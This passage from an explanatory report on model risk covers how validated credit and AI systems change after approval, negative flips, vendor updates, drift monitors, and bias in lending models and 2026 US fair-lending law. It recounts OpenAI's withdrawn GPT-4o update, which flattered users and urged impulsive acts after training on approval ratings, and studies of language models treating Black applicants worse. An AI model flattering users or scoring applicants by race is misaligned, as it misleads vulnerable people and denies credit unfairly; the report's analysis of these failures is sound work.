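The lender decides when to recalibrate its default model, but a validated model can also change without the bank deciding on it or even knowing. Each such change undermines the second premise behind the January 2026 approval, that the lender still runs what the validator tested. System changes come in four kinds.

- **Retraining.** The lender refits the default model to loans from 2024 and 2025. It controls the timing and can compare the two versions.
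- **A vendor's update.** A credit bureau revises the score that the default model uses as an input, or the company behind the bank's chat assistant replaces the underlying language model.
- **A change to prompts, tools or serving software.** An employee rewrites the assistant's instructions or connects it to the payment system, or the vendor moves the model to different chips. The model's trained parameters stay the same.
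- **A change of use.** The bank starts scoring small-business loans with the personal-loan model. The software is identical, but the validator never tested it on these applicants.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that a bank's change controls miss many changes made after validation when the system is an agent built on another company's language model. The provider can replace the model on its own schedule, so a validated system may later run on different parameters. An employee who edits the agent's instructions can also change its purpose without anyone recording a model change. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news and uses a licensed language model to turn articles into numbers. If the vendor upgrades that model, the fund's returns can shift without setting off an alert, because each stage still works as specified.

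SR 11-7 told banks to validate material changes before implementing them. That rule works only if someone knows about the change and recognises it as material. In the best-documented recent cases, the developers themselves misjudged whether a change was material.

### How a better average can hide new errors

Companies usually replace a model because the new version scores better on average. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new version gets a net 20 more cases right in every 1,000. But it can also get cases wrong that the old version got right, and the number of these new errors can vary widely for the same net gain.

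| Cases per 1,000 | Fewest new errors | Most new errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both versions | 900 | 820 |
| Newly right | 20 | 100 |
| Newly wrong | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong under both versions | 80 | 0 |

At worst, 8% of all cases are newly wrong while 10% are newly right. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a **negative flip**. Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition. For N test cases it is

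NFR = (number of cases where the old model is right and the new model is wrong) / N

The rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare updates with different error rates. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also divides the rate by the new model's error rate. The result is the share of the new model's errors that the old model would have avoided, which is 100% in the worst case above.

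For yes-or-no decisions, the lender can calculate the rate from two totals. If the versions disagree on a share d of cases, every disagreement is a flip in one direction or the other. If accuracy rises by g, then

NFR = (d − g) / 2

With d = 18% and g = 2%, the rate is 8%. The lender can measure d on new applications the day it receives the update, because comparing the two versions' decisions doesn't require outcomes. Even before it knows g, it knows that the rate is at most d/2 if the new version is at least as accurate as the old one.

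An updated model that makes 80 new errors but corrects 100 old ones is still the better model if all errors are equally harmful. However, the new errors can do more damage than the old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. The lender's loan officers may have learned that the model overstates the risk of seasonal workers, and so override those predictions. If the retrained model is right about seasonal workers but wrong about recent immigrants, the officers will override good predictions and accept bad ones until they learn its weaknesses. A high negative flip rate is therefore a reason to examine the affected cases before release, though not necessarily to reject the update.

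Negative flips are common in ordinary updates. A standard way to retrain a language model is to go back to the original general-purpose model and tune it on the old and new data together. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this improves accuracy but produces many negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines real releases of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one update, the older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the newer one chose the howler monkey. The paper also reports results for five updates within the same model family on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those,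 or at least 8%. The rate would be lower as a share of all the problems.

Sheng and Lu also searched for warning signs of the broken cases. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, the difference between the two versions' word probabilities was more often useful. No sign was best for every update. The broken cases were not simply those that were hardest for the old model, so a validator can't find them just by retesting borderline cases. The models were small and answered without extended reasoning, so the rates may differ for the larger models that companies sell as a service.

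### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

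Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests of the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who were given the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery during the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured flattery, although its published principles for the model discouraged it. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

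The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it used one of the same measures as the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it lists those ratings among the metrics for its trials. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will score well on them in both training and the trial. For the same reason, a bank validator would object to a back-test that used the loans the model was trained on.

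OpenAI spotted the problem quickly. It completed the release on Friday, saw by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But very many people used the faulty version in those few days, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

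Afterwards, OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small" and added tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some updates earlier, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

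OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year before and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is only irritating in an email draft can be dangerous in advice to someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's account is frank but contains no scores, so an outsider cannot tell how much more the new version flattered people or whether a test would have detected the increase.

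### Unchanged models that gave worse answers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

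The second fault was a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third arose when Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the next word from the model's probabilities. Its engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and they removed it in the rewrite because they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. This bug could produce completely wrong results, but only in some configurations, and it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on.

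Anthropic's routine evaluations did not pick up the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer can still be correct, and partly because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. With a fault like the first one, accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points even if every misrouted request turned a right answer into a wrong one. On a test of 1,000 new questions that a model answers with 90% accuracy, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The test would need about 5,600 questions for the drop to equal two standard deviations. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would show no drop, however many questions it had.

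Users' complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the routine change made that day. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

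Similar problems returned in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no decline, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance.

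The deletion bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, a state that a short test never reaches. Such bugs are a particular problem with long-running agents, because an agent's later behaviour depends on what the surrounding software has kept from earlier in the session.

There is little independent evidence on how such agents change over time. The software news site InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted towards editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, and users may also have given the agent different tasks. Her method is still useful because it can reveal a change before anyone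 knows whether the code works. The lender could similarly count how often an agent opens an applicant's bank statements before making a recommendation.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of a changing AI service, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

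The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study showed changed behaviour rather than lost ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model could score nearly 100% by always answering "prime" and nearly 0% by always answering "not prime". The June version also put formatting marks around its code, so even correct code would not run unedited. Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed the fall partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. This suggests that some of the ability may have remained, although users who asked in the old way no longer benefited from it.

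Sheng and Lu's flips call for similar caution, because Sheng and Lu took one answer from each version, with randomness switched off. If a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, a tiny change can flip its output. Repeated sampling would help separate such cases from lasting losses.

A change in the model's behaviour can break the lender's system even if the model has lost no ability. For example, if the lender's software is built to read a reply containing only a number, and the new version adds a polite sentence, the software may fail to read the number even though the model can still produce the right answer. Whether the ability is intact matters more for the repair. A new prompt or a small correction to the software may be enough if it is, whereas a lost ability may require going back to the old version.

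### Tracking the covariance between costs and decisions

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a drift monitor for systems that make decisions in response to costs, such as how much to trade given the cost of trading. The monitor does not need access to the model's parameters, which makes it useful for models bought from a vendor.

Let c be the cost, μ its average, and π(c) the decision that the system would take if it knew c. The system chooses the decision z that minimises c × z + h(z), where h covers everything else in its objective, such as a penalty for risk. **Regret** is the average loss from deciding on the basis of μ instead of the actual cost. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, proves that

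Regret = −∫₀¹ Cov(cₛ, π(cₛ)) / s ds, where cₛ = μ + s(c − μ)

As s goes from 0 to 1, cₛ moves from the average cost to the actual one. The minus sign is there because a system that minimises cost does less of whatever becomes more expensive, which makes the covariance negative. If its decisions did not respond to costs, the covariance and the regret would both be zero, since knowing the costs would not change them.

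The identity also holds for a single decision, with the predicted cost in place of the average. Suppose the lender approves a loan expecting to earn $200 (a cost of −$200) but loses $600. The surprise is the $800 difference. As the cost rises from −$200 to $600, approval is the best decision for the first quarter of the way, until the cost reaches zero, and refusal is best for the other three quarters. The regret is three quarters of $800, or $600, which is the amount the lender would have saved by refusing.

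Computing regret exactly usually requires re-running the decision rule on altered costs. Without that access, the bank can use an upper bound:

0 ≤ Regret ≤ −Cov(c, π(c))

This requires only a record of costs and decisions. For the single loan, the corresponding bound is the whole surprise multiplied by the whole change in the decision, which is $800.

In the affine case, where the decision changes in a straight line with the cost, regret is exactly half the bound. If a trader reduces each trade by θ for every unit of cost, the bound is θ × Var(c) and the regret is ½θ × Var(c). The factor is one half because the response grows steadily from zero to its full size along the path, and so averages half its full size. An earlier paper, *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026), equates regret with the whole covariance in this case because it counts only the c × z part of the objective and leaves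 out h. A bank that mixed the two definitions would get regret wrong by a factor of two.

Aldridge and Krawciw's worked tests use only synthetic data. In one, a simulated trading system has θ = 0.2 for the first 300 periods and θ = 1.2 afterwards, as if it had learned to react six times as strongly to costs. Its trades stay within their permitted size throughout, so a check on that limit would not raise an alarm, but true regret rises from 0.10 to 0.53. A monitor that can re-run the decision rule detects the change after 7 periods, while one that has only the recorded costs and decisions takes 55. Neither raises a false alarm in the 100 periods used to test for false alarms.

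The other test simulates a fraud model that, after retraining, wrongly declines more payments from one group of customers and fewer from everyone else. Total regret rose by only 3% and never triggered an alarm, but the ratio of regret to its upper bound triggered one after 13 batches of 1,000 payments, because the model's mistakes had become less like near misses.

The mathematics is sound, but the monitor would have practical limits at the lender. It needs actual costs, and the lender waits a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. It can also indicate a change in the system when only the world has changed. In the affine case, if costs become twice as volatile, their variance and the regret both quadruple even though the decision rule is the same. The lender could correct for this by dividing the regret by the variance of the costs. The identity also assumes that the system minimises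 an objective of the stated form. This assumption fits a trading algorithm or an approval threshold fairly well, but not a chatbot that has begun to flatter its users. How well the monitor would detect a real vendor's update is unknown.

### Whether fixing the version is enough

The lender could respond by keeping the model fixed. It can freeze the formula and software of its own default model, and some providers let customers request a dated version of a language model instead of the latest one. This prevents unplanned retraining and gives the validator a stable model to test. In spring 2026, it would also have protected some customers from the three changes to Claude Code. Anthropic says these changes did not affect its programming interface, through which other companies' software calls the models, so a bank that called the models directly, with its own instructions, would have avoided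 the problem.

It would not have avoided the faults of August 2025, which reached customers of that interface. Those customers were still using Claude Sonnet 4, but some of their requests went to the wrong servers and others passed through faulty code for choosing words. A version name usually identifies a set of trained parameters, but the answer a customer gets also depends on chips, routing and settings that the provider can change without changing the name.

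Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest defining the version more widely. Their inventory records the provider's model version, a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, its tools and the other systems it depends on. Their software also checks regularly with the provider whether the model version has changed, and a change can automatically alter the agent's validation status. This would catch an employee's edit to the instructions or an announced update, but probably not a routing fault, which changes none of the recorded items. To find a routing fault, the lender would have to run the same test cases through the live service regularly and compare the answers. Some regulators approve certain changes in advance, but this covers only planned changes.

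Freezing the version also does not protect against the risks of a change of use, and it leaves the lender more exposed to concept drift because the model cannot learn from new outcomes. Providers eventually retire old versions. A bank that stays on one version for two years may then have to accept several updates at once and will need to check for negative flips between the version it validated and a model several releases newer.

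## Bias that accuracy tests do not detect

Even if the economy is stable and the lender freezes its model, the January 2026 approval still depends on the third premise, that the chosen target and the average error capture what matters. This premise can be false from the first day, because the model could pass its back-test and still misjudge one group of applicants badly.

### Four meanings of bias

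- **Statistical bias** is an average error that differs from zero. If the model predicts a 4% default rate and 6% of borrowers default, it is statistically biased, even if it is wrong by the same amount for everyone. Back-tests are good at finding this.
- **Unequal error rates** mean that the model makes some kind of mistake more often for one group. It might wrongly rate 26% of the reliable applicants in one group as high-risk, but only 7% of those in another.
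- **Unequal outcomes** mean that the groups fare differently, whether or not the model makes mistakes. The lender might approve 64% of one group and 88% of another because their default rates really do differ.
- **Unlawful discrimination** is a legal category. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that harms a protected group disproportionately and without enough justification.

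In this report, "bias" means a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups, unless it is called "statistical bias". Such a difference is not always unlawful, because a court also considers intent, justification and the available alternatives. A biased model can pass validation for at least four reasons: it predicts the wrong thing, its inputs act as proxies for group membership, it has no outcomes for the people it rejects, or its average accuracy hides poor results for a small group.

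### Predicting the wrong thing

The best-known example comes from health care. Many US hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and some choose these patients with software that predicts each person's medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used product's scores with the medical records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use race as an input.

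Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same amount, so the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the same score, the Black patients were sicker. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed a similar gap.

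The bias arose because the model predicted medical costs and the hospital used those predictions to measure need. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The model learned this pattern correctly, so a validator who compared predicted with actual costs would have approved it, even after repeating the comparison for each race.

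Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias by simulating a selection rule that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem on its own national data. A target that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, since people who see doctors less often have fewer recorded diagnoses. Still, the experiment shows that changing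 the target can change who gets help far more than improving accuracy would.

The lender could make a similar mistake. Suppose it counts a borrower as defaulting once a payment is 90 days late, and that people who work on fishing boats fall behind every winter but repay in full every spring. The lender loses almost nothing on them. The model still correctly predicts that they will "default", the back-test confirms the prediction, and the lender refuses them loans.

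### Inputs that stand in for group membership

A model can learn patterns that correlate with race even when race is removed from its inputs. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise the classic account of this problem, Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). A model trained only for accuracy can disadvantage a protected group through proxies, which are inputs related to both group membership and the outcome.

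Bank supervisors knew about proxies long before modern machine learning. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) gave the example of a bank that uses a separate scorecard for people whose main language is Spanish. Since most of them are likely to be of Hispanic origin, the bank would in effect be sorting applicants by national origin. A person can spot that proxy by reading the list of scorecards, but a proxy that a neural network forms by combining thirty ordinary inputs is much harder to find.

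A more accurate model can also widen disparities even when proxies are not the main cause. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used records of nearly 10 million US mortgages to compare a traditional default model with a machine-learning model. The machine-learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. In a simulated credit market, it increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

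Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the new model's greater flexibility in relating ordinary inputs to default, and less to its ability to infer borrowers' race. A lender could therefore search for proxies for race, find no important ones, and still widen the gap by adopting the more accurate model. The study's interest rates come from a model of the market, so they show a likely consequence rather than what lenders actually charged.

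In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used a feature of the US mortgage market to separate discrimination from risk in the rates borrowers paid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guarantee many mortgages, charge lenders for default risk according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Since the guarantee protects the lender from default, borrowers in the same cell should pay about the same rate if the lender charges only for credit risk.

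Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than others of equivalent risk, both on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. The disparities were lower at online "fintech" lenders for the federally insured loans, and for both kinds of loan in 2018 and 2019. On earlier Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, fintech lenders' disparities were similar to those of other lenders, although Aldridge and Krawciw describe them as lower.

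This kind of bias can arise after the default model has scored an applicant. For example, a lender's model may give two applicants the same 4% risk of default, while separate pricing software charges one of them more because people in her neighbourhood rarely compare offers. A validator who examines only the default model will not detect this bias.

### Language models in lending and hiring

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing the name or stated race in an application and keeping everything else the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) used this test on loan applications based on real mortgage data. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical White applicants. On average, a Black applicant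 needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. When the researchers told the model to use no bias, the gap in approvals almost disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models favoured women but gave Black men lower scores than White men with similar qualifications. The differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. A validator who tested only by race might miss part of this bias, because higher scores for Black women could offset lower scores for Black men.

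Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but often failed once the prompt contained realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and a demand to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and any differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

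Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to current products. The disagreement about direction is more useful to the lender. If the lender asks a language model to summarise applications for its loan officers, it can't assume which group the summaries will favour, or that an instruction that worked in another company's prompt will work in its own. It has to run paired tests on its complete setup. These tests need no repayment records, so the lender can repeat them after every update. However, they miss proxies because they hold constant the addresses, jobs and credit histories that differ between groups.

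### People the lender refuses

Suppose the model estimates a 25% risk of default for applicants with less than two years of credit history, when their true risk is 10%, and the lender refuses them all. If 1,000 such people apply each year, the lender turns away 900 who would have repaid. None of these mistakes appears in the back-test, because a person without a loan has no repayment record. If half of recent immigrants have short histories, compared with a tenth of other applicants, the mistakes also fall disproportionately on immigrants.

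Retraining won't fix the problem as long as the lender keeps refusing everyone in the group, because the new data will leave them out too. The lender can therefore see from its records when it approved a borrower who defaulted, but not when it refused an applicant who would have repaid.

Overrides provide some evidence about applicants who score below the cut-off. Loan officers sometimes approve such applicants anyway, and the lender can then see whether they repay. But officers choose these people for a reason, such as large deposits at the bank, so they may be safer than others with the same score. The officers' choices can also be unfair. In 1997, the OCC told its examiners to compare applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from protected groups who had similar scores.

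The lender could get better evidence from a small experiment in which it approves 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse for having a short history. If the model is right, about 25 will default and, at a loss of $6,000 each, cost the lender about $150,000 before interest. If the true risk is 10%, about 10 will default. The standard deviation around the predicted 25 is about 4, so the experiment would probably distinguish between the two rates. It would still take a year, and a validator would have to persuade managers to make loans that their own approved model rates as bad.

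### Small groups in a good average

Averages can hide errors even among people who receive loans. Suppose the model predicts an 8% default rate for a group of 400 of the 10,000 borrowers in the back-test, but only 4% of the group default.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged group | 400 | 32 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 368 | 396 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 412 |

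The total number of predicted defaults looks accurate, even though the model predicts twice the actual risk for everyone in the small group. Testing that group separately would probably reveal the error, since the 16 actual defaults are about three standard deviations below the 32 predicted. If the group had only 100 borrowers, the model would predict 8 defaults and 4 would occur, a difference that could easily be chance. The validator needs roughly 180 borrowers before an error of this size reaches two standard deviations, and more for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women.

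Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, generally prohibits US lenders from asking for an applicant's race on a personal loan, although mortgage lenders must collect it. Outside mortgages, analysts therefore usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates make differences between racial groups harder to measure.

### Why fairness measures conflict

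A validator with the right data for each group must still choose which measures to compare, because the most common ones mathematically cannot all be equal across groups that default at different rates.

Suppose the lender flags some applicants as high-risk. For any one group, let

- p be the share who would default;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged applicants who would default;
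- FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag;
- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags.

In a group of N people, pN would default, and the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all the flags, so the number of wrong flags is p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives

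FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to analyse software that predicts reoffending. Suppose a credit model has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups, A and B, whose default rates are 30% and 10%. In both groups, half of the applicants it flags default, and it flags 60% of defaulters. But the false positive rate is 3/7 × 1 × 0.6, or 25.7%, in group A, and 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, in group B. An applicant who would repay is therefore almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

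No adjustment to the model can remove this conflict entirely. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the default rates are equal, if every flag is correct, or if the model catches no defaulters. If the lender insists on a false positive rate of 6.7% for group A and keeps PPV at 0.5, the model can flag only about 47 of the 300 defaulters in every 1,000 applicants and misses the other 253.

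Overall accuracy doesn't help the validator choose. We can compare the model above with a hypothetical second model that has equal false positive rates, using 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | First model, group A | First model, group B | Second model, group A | Second model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 60 | 180 | 60 |
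| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 60 | 105 | 135 |
| False positive rate | 25.7% | 6.7% | 15% | 15% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% | 63% | 31% |

Both models flag 480 people, 240 of them wrongly, and both miss 160 defaulters. Each has an overall accuracy of 80%. A validator who looks only at the combined results can't tell them apart, but the second model wrongly flags 75 fewer applicants from group A and 75 more from group B.

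The validator therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice should depend on what the lender does with a flag. If the lender refuses everyone flagged, the false positive rate matters most to applicants, because it is the chance that someone who would have repaid is refused a loan. If the lender uses predicted risk to set interest rates, it matters more that 6% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 6% actually default in every group, since otherwise one group pays for risk it does not pose. These are judgements about harm, which the validator should state openly and ask managers and lawyers to approve.

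The false positive rate is also harder to measure in practice than to calculate in an example, because the lender must know which refused applicants would have repaid. A lender that chooses this measure therefore needs something like the experiment with 100 loans.

### How a disparity can grow after approval

A model can treat two groups equally when a validator tests it and unequally a year later just because of data drift within one group. This can happen even if nobody changes the model and the relation between inputs and defaults stays the same.

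Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of reliable applicants with short credit histories and 5% of those with longer ones. When the model is approved, 10% of reliable applicants in each group have short histories, so each group has a false positive rate of 7.5%. The lender then starts advertising on a price-comparison website that is popular with young people in group B.

| | At approval | One year later |
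|---|---|---|
| Short histories in group A | 10% | 10% |
| Short histories in group B | 10% | 50% |
| False positive rate in group A | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| False positive rate in group B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Overall false positive rate | 7.5% | 8.5% |

If group B makes up a tenth of all applicants, the overall rate rises by only one point while the gap between the groups grows from zero to ten points. The share of applicants with short histories rises from 10% to 14%, which gives a population stability index of about 0.015, far below the usual warning level of 0.10. The lender would have to monitor each group separately to notice the gap.

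In 1997, the OCC described a commercial form of this problem. Banks sent loan offers to people within a range of credit scores, and those with weaker scores accepted more often than expected. Losses could far exceed the projection even though borrowers at each score behaved much as the model had predicted. A bank notices that kind of shift because it loses money, but when the shift leads to wrongful refusals, most of the harm falls on the applicants.

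### Model risk or legal compliance

Many bankers would say that discrimination is a matter for the compliance department, and the current US guidance on model risk fits that view. SR 26-2 defines model risk in purely financial terms and does not mention fairness, bias or discrimination. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies do not ask banks to monitor results by group, so they could address discrimination only through the guidance's general footnote on violations of law.

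The OCC's 1997 bulletin listed compliance with fair-lending rules among the responsibilities of managers who use credit-scoring models, along with regular validation and the review of overrides. Half of its appendix covered model accuracy, and the other half covered discrimination. The OCC warned banks against inputs that add little to a score but put a protected group at a statistically significant disadvantage.

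It also set out four conditions that all had to be met for disparate impact. An input had to be neutral on its face, the bank had to apply it evenly, and it had to harm a protected group disproportionately. The bank also had to either lack a business need for the input or have an alternative that predicted about as well and discriminated less.

The bulletin did not set a demanding standard. The OCC accepted an input as justified if it had a statistical relation to loan performance and an understandable relation to an applicant's creditworthiness. This test did not cover how loan performance was defined, so it would not have detected a mistake like the one in the hospital software. The OCC also said it would look closely at banks that replaced an input a vendor had found predictive, which could have discouraged banks from trying fairer alternatives.

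Still, the bulletin presented fairness and validation to the same reader. The OCC withdrew it in April 2026, describing it only as discussing "credit score modeling practices". The discrimination statutes did not change.

Banks have good reasons to keep model validation separate from reviews for discrimination. Legislatures and courts decide which groups the law protects, and a statistician has no special authority to decide whether false positives are worse than unequal interest rates. A bank that asked every validator to interpret discrimination law would probably get inconsistent answers. Compliance staff also examine things a validator may never see, such as advertising and how employees treat people in branches.

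These reasons support leaving the final legal judgement to compliance, but they don't justify excluding group errors from validation. If the model gives a group a 25% risk when its true risk is 10%, the model is wrong, and the bank loses good customers whether or not the law protects that group. Finding the error takes a validator's skills and access to data. Compliance testing also tends to follow legal liability, so a bank that relies on it alone may stop looking for an error when the law changes, even if the error remains. It makes more sense for validators to measure errors by group and explain the conflicts between measures, and for managers and lawyers to decide what the bank will accept.

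### The law in December 2026

US federal agencies have recently removed much of the legal pressure to look for unintended bias. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers the lender's personal loans. Congress passed it in 1974 to prohibit discrimination by sex or marital status, and extended it to race, age and other characteristics in 1976. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", or disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, five days after the OCC withdrew its bulletin, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removed the test.

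In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act prohibits discriminating against an applicant but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing cases. The CFPB acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s support the old reading, that the Act also covers discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and adopted its proposal unchanged.

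Under the new rule, neutral criteria that act as proxies are still unlawful if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals", according to the commentary quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. That wording seems not to cover a proxy that a model learns without the bank's knowledge. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test algorithms for accidental bias. Two firms that sell such testing joined the lawsuit because they expect to lose business.

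The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force. The plaintiffs in that first case, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, argue that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects as well as intent. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. In November the Bureau asked the judge to uphold the rule (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). Two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

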